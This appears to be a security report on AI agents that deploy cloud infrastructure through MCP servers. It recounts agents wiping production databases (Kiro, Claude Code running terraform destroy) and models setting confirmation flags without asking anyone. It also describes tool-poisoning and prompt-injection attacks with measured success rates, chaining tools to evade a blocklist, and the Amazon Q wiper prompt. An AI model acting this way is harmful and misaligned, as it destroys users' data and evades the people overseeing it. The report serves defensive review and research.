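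LocalStack, which sells an AWS emulator that runs on a developer's own machine, staged such a loss with an agent. In *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State*, Mishra (2026) describes giving Claude Code the company's MCP server and a sample application that stores requests in a database table. The agent deployed the application and saved a snapshot. The LocalStack team then made a one-line change that looked harmless. The next deployment succeeded, but it wiped every record from the table. The agent noticed and restored the snapshot. The demonstration shows that a successful deployment through an MCP server can wipe a table, but it is weak evidence of how often agents notice such a loss, because LocalStack was advertising its snapshots and the agent had saved one just beforehand.

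### When the edit is somewhere else

A deployment can make dangerous changes that weren't part of the user's edit. One user in Pulumi's community archive had changed only a role used by a build pipeline, but the preview showed Pulumi replacing a database because its name and user name no longer matched the description. A setting called `protect` blocked the replacement. On AWS re:Post, a second user reported that upgrading a code library had caused the replacement of a table in DynamoDB, another AWS database service.

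AWS's documentation does not always reliably show whether a change will replace a database. The general guide uses a database's port number as an example of a property that forces replacement, but the reference page for the same resource lists the port under "some interruptions". The reference page also says that users can delete the line naming the snapshot after restoring from it, then says that without this line CloudFormation creates an empty instance and deletes the original. An agent tidying up a template could remove that line in good faith. A preview of the actual change is better evidence than either page.

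### Thirteen hours at Amazon

On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times linked a December 2025 AWS interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source said the agent had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper had four unnamed sources. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

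Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and wrote that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although it had earlier told the newspaper only that the second incident did not touch a "customer facing AWS service".

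The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not say in its post whether Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. In the newspaper's text, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

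So Amazon is probably right that the role was the problem to fix, since a person with that role could have done the same damage. Amazon also said, according to The Decoder, that AI's involvement was "a coincidence." That is harder to accept if the agent chose the destructive remedy itself, which only the anonymous sources claim. Neither side mentions a third-party integration. Kiro is Amazon's product, and the engineer was using it on Amazon's systems.

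### The DataTalks.Club database

The second case is better documented because the person responsible wrote it up. Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning to work with data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how he lost two and a half years of student submissions on 26 February 2026 while moving a different website to AWS.

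He used Claude Code to run Terraform and added the new site to the setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, then asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. After failing to finish the cleanup piece by piece, the agent wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, which removes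 everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this seemed logical and did not stop it.

The command destroyed the network, the servers and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. It also deleted the automated snapshots, as happens by default when someone deletes an RDS instance. AWS found a copy that the customer could not see, as the platform had at PocketOS, and restored it 24 hours later.

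Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file led to duplicates but did not delete anything. The deletion happened after Grigorev found the file, because a command meant to remove a few duplicates now applied to the whole platform. A reviewer who read only the command would have seen the same two words in either case.

Grigorev mentions no MCP server or other third-party integration in his account. The agent ran Terraform and the AWS command-line program directly. He blames himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

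### Faulty code, exposed secrets and bills

A deployment can do harm without destroying any data, most simply by replacing a working version with a faulty one. In a training exercise from EKS Workshop, which teaches Amazon's service for running applications on Kubernetes, a configuration change makes the new copy of a shopping-cart service crash repeatedly. If the old configuration exists only in the running system, overwriting it also removes the easiest way to restore the working version.

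Deploying can also publish something private. If an agent has written a password or key into the code, the deployment copies it to wherever the code runs. If that code runs in the browser, every visitor to the website receives the secret. In one of its demonstrations, LocalStack told the agent not to hardcode a secret. A template can expose data more directly, by switching on `PubliclyAccessible` for a database or by including a faulty access policy that opens a storage bucket to the public. LocalStack gives the bucket example in another post.

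Templates can also contain resources that change permissions in an AWS account. AWS warns users about this and asks them to acknowledge it before deploying. An agent that can deploy such templates could expand the permissions meant to limit it.

A deployment can also run up costs. LocalStack's *Give Your Coding Agent a Real Cloud to Break* describes every wrong guess in a real account as "a real resource, a real bill". The company sells an alternative to using real accounts, but the point holds. An agent that retries a failed deployment may leave paid resources behind each time, and keeping old databases after replacement as a precaution costs money too.

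### Seeing the change first

A preview computes the changes without making them. Terraform calls this a plan, and CloudFormation calls it a change set, which a user creates, reviews and then executes as a separate step. AWS gives an example on its database blog, using a toolkit called CDK that generates CloudFormation templates from ordinary code. A developer changes a table's type from `Table` to the newer `TableV2`, and the preview shows:

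```
[-] AWS::DynamoDB::Table OrdersTable794EDED1 destroy
[+] AWS::DynamoDB::GlobalTable OrdersTable794EDED1
```

These two lines include the word "destroy" but don't mention the orders in the table, and because the names match, a reader could mistake the change for a harmless conversion. AWS explains that the data would be lost. A person needs to know that, and to find the two lines among what may be hundreds of others.

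A preview also doesn't prevent damage if the agent can both create a change set and execute it, because there is no approval step between the two. The command that destroyed DataTalks.Club's infrastructure ran with Terraform's auto-approve option, which skips the usual confirmation. Prisma describes an agent that was asked to add one database field and dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. Prisma also says that when its own tool blocked an unattended run with a warning, the error message included the flag that bypasses it, `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish a task will probably treat that message as an instruction to use the flag.

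### Why rollback does not bring back the data

In a staged rollout, the platform introduces a new version gradually and keeps the old one running until the new one works. The crash in the EKS exercise therefore need not take the shop offline, since the old copy was still running while the new one failed. This method works well for programs because a platform can run several copies side by side. It protects less against an emptied database, because an application may start normally on empty tables and pass its health checks.

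Rolling back a deployment means deploying the previous version again. This restores the code because a repository usually holds a complete copy of each version. Customers' orders, however, exist only in the database and any backups of it, so if the new code deletes them, redeploying the old code does not bring them back. The new code may also have rewritten records in a form that the old code cannot read.

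In the encryption example, rollback would make the data loss worse. Removing the added line changes `StorageEncrypted` again, so CloudFormation would have to replace the database again. It would create a third database, which would be empty, and delete the second, along with any orders customers had placed since the first deployment.

An agent's own undo button covers even less. Kiro's *Never lose your way* describes a feature that "rolls back everything", which it specifies as the agent's file changes and the conversation history. Neither includes a cloud database. LocalStack's snapshots do contain data, but loading one replaces the emulator's current state, so anything written after the snapshot is lost.

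With deletion protection on, AWS refuses to delete an RDS instance and promises that a DynamoDB table can't be deleted by "any user or process". It is off by default for both. In the encryption example, deletion protection would save the old database, but the shop would probably already be using the empty one by the time CloudFormation tried to delete the old one. The shop would have an outage, but its data would be intact.

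A team can set CloudFormation to keep the old resource when an update replaces it, or to take a snapshot before deleting it. If the resource does not support snapshots, the snapshot option deletes it without one. A stack policy can forbid the replacement altogether.

An agent that edits the template may be able to remove these protections in the same edit. Grigorev enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS afterwards. He acknowledges that a command can turn it off, but values the extra step it adds before a deletion. He also set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest backup and runs a query on it. Those backups are the stronger protection, as long as the agent's credential cannot delete them.

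### What a "deploy" tool can replace

A reviewer therefore cannot judge a deploy tool by its name. LocalStack's MCP server has a tool called `localstack-deployer`, which LocalStack describes as able to "deploy and destroy" infrastructure. A gateway that allows this tool by name allows both actions. Even a tool with no destroy option can delete a database if it accepts a template, because the template determines which resources are replaced. `destructiveHint: false` would be wrong for such a tool, even if a directory accepts it, because the tool does more than add resources.

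The reviewer needs to know which resources the tool can reach and which of them hold data. An AWS re:Post answer to a user whose deployment had deleted a table recommends keeping databases in a separate stack from code that changes often. If the tool can update only the code stack, a bad template is much less likely to replace the database. Claude suggested a similar separation to Grigorev before he merged the two projects.

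Some operations are narrow enough to assess easily. According to AWS, CloudFormation's stack refactoring can reorganise existing resources but cannot create, delete or reconfigure them. For a general deploy tool, the reviewer can submit a change like the encryption edit to a disposable copy of the system and see whether the tool stops at the preview or carries out the change, reports success and leaves the database empty.

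## What if the integration itself is malicious, faulty or changed after approval?

The tools that erased the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club databases worked as designed. A review must also consider integrations whose developers intend harm, make a mistake, or change the software after a customer has approved it. By then the host already trusts the server, which may hold a credential that permits deletion.

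### Instructions in a tool's description

A hostile author can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, because the model reads every description before starting on the user's task. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection in which the planted text comes from the integration itself. The attack may work without the poisoned tool ever running. Argument descriptions and tool results can also contain such instructions.

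Instructions hidden in a tool's description can concern any tool in the session. Suppose a user has connected a stranger's weather server and a cloud platform's own server. The weather server has no access to the platform, but its author can guess the names of a popular server's tools. If the weather tool's description leads the model to call `delete_volume`, the host sends that call to the platform's server, which carries it out with a valid credential. A reviewer who examined only the platform's server would find nothing wrong, so the reviewer also has to check which other servers will share a session with the delete tool.

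*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often such steering works. The researchers tested 18 models, each with eleven agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and with OpenAI's API alone. Each run connected the agent to an honest server, with five tools for files and web requests, and to a hostile server with poisoned tool definitions. The user's request was harmless. In most scenarios, the hostile text was meant to make the agent send a planted secret to a web address the researchers controlled. With 45 scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, which they ran in July 2026.

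The attack succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9% of those that produced a verdict. In 1,371 of them the agent made the call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the researchers' address, mostly because the call went to a dummy tool on the hostile server. In another 487 a request reached the address without the secret, and in 255 the secret arrived too. Only the honest server's web tools could reach that address, so in these 742 combinations, about 8% of those with a verdict, the hostile server's text had caused the agent to misuse the honest server's tool. Steering an agent towards a delete tool would work the same way, although the researchers did not measure deletions, and a model may be less likely to delete a volume than to send a file.

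The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Nine of the twelve configurations fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence in the code of any of them. The framework Pydantic AI had a lower rate (16.6%) because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block the scenarios where the hostile server copied a legitimate tool's name.

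The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging, but the scenarios were based on published techniques that may have been in the models' training data. Also, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP library replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, another framework, answered that its library should pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is reasonable, since a library that rewrote descriptions would break legitimate tools, and no library can protect a user who installs malicious software and gives it a password. But together they leave the defence to the model and to whoever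 approved the server.

If the user has given the server a credential for the cloud platform, a hostile operator can call the platform's API directly, without having to fool a model. No tool call passes through the host, so the host has nothing to show the user.

### Ordinary flaws

Servers with accidental flaws are probably much more common than malicious ones. For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan, Li and colleagues gathered 1,899 open-source servers up to 20 March 2025, four months after MCP's release, and scanned the code of the 583 that had at least ten stars on GitHub. They found vulnerabilities in 42 of these, or 7.2%. The most common was a key or password left in the published files, which affected 3.6%. They found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies had written for their own products.

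A second scanner, built for MCP, flagged possible tool poisoning in four of 73 servers (5.5%), a sample too small for a reliable estimate. Hasan and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026 but kept these percentages, so the figures still describe the spring of 2025.

The number of MCP servers has since grown greatly. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and ran a pattern-based scanner on the code of 14,353. The most common serious finding, in 9.57% of those scanned, was that the server accepts network requests without checking who sent them. A manual check confirmed 71% of a sample of these findings. If such a server offers a delete tool, anyone who can reach the server can delete things with the owner's credential.

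### Safe tools that are unsafe together

Some flaws arise only when tools are used together, so a reviewer who tests each tool separately could miss them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool blocks a list of dangerous commands, including the one that deletes files, but it checks only the wording of a command, not the contents of any file the command runs. An agent could therefore use the second tool to write the blocked delete command into a file, then use the first to run that file.

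The researchers had an attacker in mind, but an overeager agent trying to get around a refusal, as some did in OpenAI's tests, might find the same route.

Ordinary code analysis tends to miss these combinations because it follows calls between functions, and the two tools never call each other. The agent chooses their order while it works, and what passes between them may be a file, a database record or a changed setting. To find such links, Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a program that reads a server's source code and uses a language model to propose what each tool takes in and what it can affect. It then maps which tools could feed which others, discards implausible paths by fixed rules, and drafts a test for each remaining path.

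They ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a combination of tools. These automated reports give little indication of how many servers are vulnerable. To check them, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and source, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports for those servers on isolated machines. They confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved combinations.

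For those 19, they also ran the last tool by itself from the same starting state, and the harmful effect never occurred. This is the best evidence for their argument because it rules out the simpler explanation that the last tool was unsafe by itself. But the 19 cases came from only nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced almost a third of the combination reports but none of the sampled ones, so the confirmation rate may not hold for them. SCAN-MCP also examines one server at a time, while users often connect several.

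It can be hard to find anyone responsible for such a flaw. The researchers reported a combination in a widely used browser-automation server that could send a private local file to an attacker's website. The server's makers at first ruled the problem out of scope, but about two weeks later they fixed it by changing how the server handles file uploads.

### Servers that change after approval

A customer approves a server as it is on the day of the review. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term "rug pull" for a server that changes its behaviour after an audit. According to the catalogue, MCP does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time, and the customer has no update to install or refuse.

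The definitions can also change after approval. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates this with a server built on a standard MCP library. After the user approved a harmless description, the server returned an altered one when the host requested the tool list again in the same session. Nothing in the protocol alerted the host. The paper also shows that invisible characters can give the model text that the person approving the tool never sees. Text hidden by similar means failed in all 209 attempts in tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, so for now hidden text is probably less dangerous than a visible change of wording that nobody reviews.

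Changes are common, though most are presumably innocent. Among 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed, even if the description was only reworded. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. A customer who trusts the familiar name now reaches a machine that earlier reviewers never examined, although many of these servers may only have switched hosting companies. The registry does not record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to count how often the tools themselves changed.

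### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025 an outsider put an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant. In MCP's terms the extension is closer to a host than to a server, but customers receive updates to both in much the same way, from a publisher they have already decided to trust.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the cause was an access token for the extension's public code repository, with broader permissions than it needed. The outsider obtained the token and used it to add code, which AWS's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0. A companion bulletin, *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025), explains that the token leaked because AWS's build service ran outsiders' proposed code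 in an environment that also held the token.

AWS described the added code only as malicious. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the code prompted the assistant to wipe the user's system and delete cloud resources through AWS's command-line program. The article dates the outsider's first proposal to 13 July and the release to 17 July. The extension had more than 964,000 installs over its whole history, but the number of customers who received version 1.84.0 is not public.

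AWS concluded that the code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, and changed nothing in their environments. SC Media reports that the person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media the code was defective on purpose, as a warning. Both accounts may be true. In either case, no check by AWS stopped the release, and what protected customers was a mistake in the malicious code or its author's restraint. Nobody knows whether the assistant would have followed the instruction if it had arrived intact.

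AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. It also told customers to remove existing copies of 1.84.0, which still contained the code. AWS strengthened its build service against this kind of leak and advised customers not to build untrusted contributors' proposals automatically and to revoke write permissions that are not essential. In January 2026, AWS responded to another weakness that researchers had demonstrated, in the build settings of its open-source repositories (AWS, 2026). This time it audited all its other public repositories and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

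### What reviews, signatures, pins and scans can detect

Customers have several ways to check an integration, and all of them work less well when someone else hosts the server.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot see on a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | Coding errors, hidden behaviour, unsafe combinations of tools | Whether the operator runs the code that the reviewer read |
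| Signing | A false publisher, or alteration after the publisher signed | New code behind signed definitions |
| Pinning a software version | An update that the customer has not approved | Any change, because the customer installs nothing |
| Pinning tool definitions | A changed name, description or input schema | New code behind the same definitions |
| Automated scanning | Known warning signs in text or code | Unpublished code, and anything that changes after the scan |

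A source review can find the widest range of problems, if the customer runs the same code. While installing servers for their study, Hasan and colleagues noticed one that automatically approved sensitive operations, such as stopping a project, by default. The MCP scanner had missed it because it reads only the tools' descriptions. But a review covers only one version. The Amazon Q code was in a public repository and still reached customers four days after the outsider's first proposal.

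A publisher signs a release by attaching a cryptographic mark that lets customers verify who released it and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would expose an impostor's copy of an integration, but it would not have exposed the malicious code in Amazon Q, because AWS itself published that release. It also would not expose a poisoned description that a hostile author had signed.

Pinning keeps an integration in a known state. A customer can fix the version number or, better, record a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) and refuse anything that doesn't match. Customers who had pinned an earlier version of the Amazon Q extension would have avoided 1.84.0, but those who had pinned 1.84.0 itself would have kept it until they read AWS's notice. Someone therefore still has to follow security announcements and update the pin.

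With a remote server, the host can at least pin the tool definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli propose that the host store a hash of each tool's description and schema when it first connects, then warn the user or reject the tool if either changes. None of the frameworks they examined compares a new tool list with the previous one. Kraishan counted many rewordings, which suggests that most warnings from such a check would be about harmless edits.

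Scanning is the easiest check to automate, but the published results for scanners that read only tool definitions are poor. A simple scanner by Shaikh and Montaruli rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool by name. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a worse result for a scanner from Cisco. It caught 15.9% of the tampered cases and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, so it was about as likely to flag an untampered server as a tampered one. The test used only the scanner's built-in text patterns, not the language model it can also use.

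Using a language model to check tools does not solve the problem if the model is also given only their descriptions. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that Cisco's model-based check labelled tools unsafe merely because they had powerful legitimate functions. Such a check is likely to flag an honestly described delete tool and may pass a tool that has destructive code but a mild description.

Scanners that read source code do better, but they find different problems. On the 100 sampled servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 83% of SCAN-MCP's reports, against 37% for AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and 19% for Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner. Yet AI-Infra-Guard found 43 real single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) shows a similar pattern for agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Of 35,600 skills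 that at least one of three scanners flagged, 82% had a flag from only one. A clean result from a single scanner is therefore weak evidence that an integration is safe, and adding scanners creates more false alarms to check by hand.

A scanner can check only what a remote server returns at the time of the scan. Repeating the scan, as OpenAI does for the tools it lists, shortens the time a changed definition goes unnoticed, but it cannot reveal new code behind an unchanged definition. A customer can avoid most of this risk by running a reviewed and pinned copy of the server on its own machines. If the supplier offers only a hosted version, the customer can still limit the damage by giving it a credential that cannot delete anything important.

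## Is a person asked before a destructive tool runs?

A server that isn't malicious and never changes can still delete the wrong database if the model makes a mistaken tool call. Under the MCP specification, a person should be able to stop such a call, but either the host or the server can ask for confirmation, so each developer can assume that the other's software does it.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often neither the server nor the host asks a person to confirm before a destructive tool runs. The researchers read the source code of servers and hosts to work out what would happen, under default settings, when each destructive tool was used with each host. Their broad definition of "destructive" includes sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands, as well as irreversible deletion and overwriting.

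### One tool on four hosts

One server in the official MCP registry has a tool that drops (deletes) a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but if the host cannot relay the question, it goes ahead anyway. Suppose an agent is tidying up a test system and picks the production database by mistake. With Cline, a coding agent, as the host, the call would go like this:

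1. The model chooses the tool and fills in the name of the production database.
2. Cline forwards the call without prompting the user, which is its default for MCP tools.
3. The server checks whether Cline can relay a question and finds that it cannot.
4. The server skips its question and drops the database.

The server's author wrote a confirmation, and it would work in a test with a different host. The table shows how this tool, which fails open, and a version rewritten to fail closed would each behave under the defaults that Yao and colleagues found in four hosts.

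| Host | Prompts before the call | Relays the server's question | Tool that fails open | Tool that fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | User answers twice | User answers twice |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | User answers once, to the host | User approves, then the server refuses |
| Goose | No | Yes | User answers once, to the server | User answers once, to the server |
| Cline | No | No | Database dropped, nobody asked | Server refuses |

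Failing closed protects the database in Cline, but it makes the tool useless in Gemini CLI because the server can't detect that the user has already approved the deletion.

### What servers do

The registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 suited the study, all in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues took the 200 of these with the most stars and another 800 at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, mostly from signs such as the word "delete" in a tool's name. The researchers read 366 of the flagged tools more closely, judged 269 destructive, and sorted those into five tiers by what the server does before it acts.

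| Tier | The server's default behaviour | Example | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither confirms nor labels the tool as destructive | A `delete_file` tool that removes the file at once | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | A `delete_contact` tool with `destructiveHint: true` | 20% |
| T2 | Requires something that the model can supply | A tool that replies "Set confirm=true to delete" | 8.9% |
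| T3 | Asks a person if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | The drop-database tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | A tool that returns an error when the host does not support elicitation | 0.5% |

The study's main estimate for servers, which combines the top two tiers, is that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%). The split between those two tiers is much less certain, with an interval for T0 of 43–88%.

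The 90% estimate also depends heavily on a correction for destructive tools that the flagging program missed. The researchers listed every tool in 40 repositories and found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Almost all the missed tools lacked any confirmation, and adding them raised the estimate. Among the flagged tools alone, T2 made up 28%. Still, no single repository accounts for the estimate, which stayed between 87% and 91% when the researchers left out any one of the 17 repositories that contained missed tools.

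Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 tools without seeing the models' answers and chose the same tier for 58. They agreed less about what counts as destructive. Of the 56 tools the people were sure about, the models had labelled five as destructive that the people thought reversible or harmless, such as a tool for renaming a project.

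Very few servers ask a person before a destructive action. In 19 of the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools do so by default, using elicitation. When the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools block the action, 30 carry it out, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

Some developers deliberately let their servers run tools without first obtaining confirmation. Yao and colleagues cite a server for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. Its confirmation rules let tool calls proceed by default when the server cannot use elicitation to ask the user. According to the notes for a server that controls the mapping program QGIS, it skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The MCP specification does not clearly forbid either choice.

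### A flag that the model can set

A typical T2 tool works like this simplified one:

```python
def drop_database(name, confirm=False):
    if not confirm:
        return "Set confirm=true to drop this database."
    database.drop(name)
```

When a tool refuses to run until an argument is changed, nothing makes the model ask the user first, although a developer might reasonably expect it to because the refusal looks like a confirmation dialog. The refusal message names the argument to change, and the model can complete the task by changing it. On some servers, the first call returns a preview and a token, and the second call must include the token. The model receives the token, so it can make the second call by itself.

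Yao and colleagues tested this with a harmless server that stores notes in memory. The user asked for one note to be deleted, and in 135 of 160 runs the model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, set `confirm` to true on its first call. It had not checked with the user, and the server had not yet requested the flag. The deletion was legitimate, but the server would have received the same call if the model had picked the wrong note.

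A flag or preview can still be useful. A preview that lists 4,000 records may help a model detect that its filter was too broad, and if the host prompts the user for every call, the second call gives the user another chance to review the action. Neither is an approval step, because the model itself sets the flag that is meant to catch its mistakes.

### What hosts do

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, mainly the most popular in each category. Twenty-five are applications, such as coding agents, chat programs and workflow platforms. The other 16 are software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP call after a fresh installation. A second agent, from another company, retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome every time.

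By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n and OpenHands. Only seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls: VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model.

The result for SDKs is less alarming than it sounds, because a library has no screen of its own to show a dialog on, and 12 of the 16 let the developer add an approval option or run a check before each call. But a developer who copies the minimal example from the documentation gets an agent that never asks for approval. A post from March on the Model Context Protocol blog suggests that some developers would not mind, because those who build autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on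 sandboxes (closed-off environments) instead.

Labelling a tool as destructive has almost no effect in these hosts. Setting `destructiveHint: true` made no difference in 39 of the 41, which either prompt anyway or never prompt. Codex CLI is the only host with fixed rules that use the hint, and it already prompts for tools with no annotations. The 20% of destructive tools in T1 are therefore hardly better protected than the 70% in T0.

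When no one is present to approve a tool call, a host may also refuse it or let it run. In the researchers' unattended runs, Codex CLI refused the test server's deletion. Crush prompts when a user is present but approves calls automatically in unattended runs, so a reviewer who tests it by hand would see a dialog that does not appear in a nightly job.

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 open-source MCP applications on GitHub. They found that 37.2% contained a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. The proportion is similar in Yao and colleagues' much smaller sample, where eight of the 25 applications (32%) have such a step by default, counting Codex CLI.

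Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether it is active by default. They disagree about at least one application, 5ire, which Majeed and colleagues give as an example of one that asks before each call and Yao and colleagues list as having no approval step by default. The approval setting may be off in a new installation, or the researchers may have read different versions of the code.

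Majeed and colleagues also found that in 77.2% of the applications, the user can enable or disable particular servers or tools in advance. The user can turn off a delete tool that nobody needs, but once a tool is on, the model can call it at any time. The most common arrangement (40.0%) was a list of enabled servers or tools plus a log, with no approval step. A fifth of the applications had neither a list nor an approval step. All the applications studied are open source, so the figures may not describe commercial products.

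### Both sides together

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, giving more weight to tools that represented a larger part of the registry. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, the call runs without an enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs, and the server prompts the user in 2.9%, through either elicitation or a separate web page. In most of the remaining pairs, Qwen Code leaves the decision to its language model. When the SDKs are included, the share that runs without enforced approval rises to 74.9%.

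These percentages are shares of software combinations, and every host counts equally, whether it has millions of users or a few thousand. Because servers rarely request approval, the unapproved share depends mostly on the share of hosts that don't prompt, which is 64% for the applications. A different list of hosts would have produced a different result.

Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share to 47.5%, which implies that almost no tool would run unapproved in those seven. For these, the researchers had to rely on vendors' documentation, which is weaker evidence than source code. The figures also describe default settings, and users change those. For example, clicking "always allow" in VS Code removes the prompt, while an administrator may have added one to LibreChat.

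### What happened when someone planted an instruction

The researchers also ran agents against their notes server to see whether a missing approval step matters in practice. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and a tool's result contained a planted instruction to delete another. They ran each of five low-cost models 240 times, spread over four SDKs with default approval settings.

Four of the five models deleted the second note, in 479 of their 960 combined runs. GPT-4o-mini deleted it in 215 of its 240 runs, Qwen3.7-Flash in 153, Mistral Small in 101 and Gemma 4 in 10. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted it. The number of deletions varied little between SDKs, from 105 to 126.

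The rates are a poor guide to stronger models, which resisted planted instructions much better in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The results after a model decided to delete the note are more informative because they depend on the server and the SDK. All 180 attempts succeeded when the server had only a destructive label, and 299 of 344 succeeded when it required a `confirm` flag, which the model set itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never followed the planted text, but it readily set the flag for the user's own request. Its own judgment prevented the unwanted deletion, and the flag would not have stopped the deletion if that judgment had failed.

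### Three possible remedies

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the same pairs. The last column covers tools that their program flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. It gives the share of pairs in which the user would still have to answer a question. All figures are for the 25 applications.

| Default behaviour | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses because it cannot ask | User must answer for a harmless flagged tool |
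|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would help little, because most destructive tools have no confirmation question to show the user. But it would fix the drop-database tool in Cline, and it would add almost no extra prompts for users.

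Failing closed would stop every unapproved call, but more than two-thirds of the pairs would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host's own prompt. Authors would probably not tolerate this for long. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server needs to refuse only when nobody has been asked. The server would have to trust the host's declaration. The Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations is considering a draft on checks before a call, and lists their relation to human approval as an open question.

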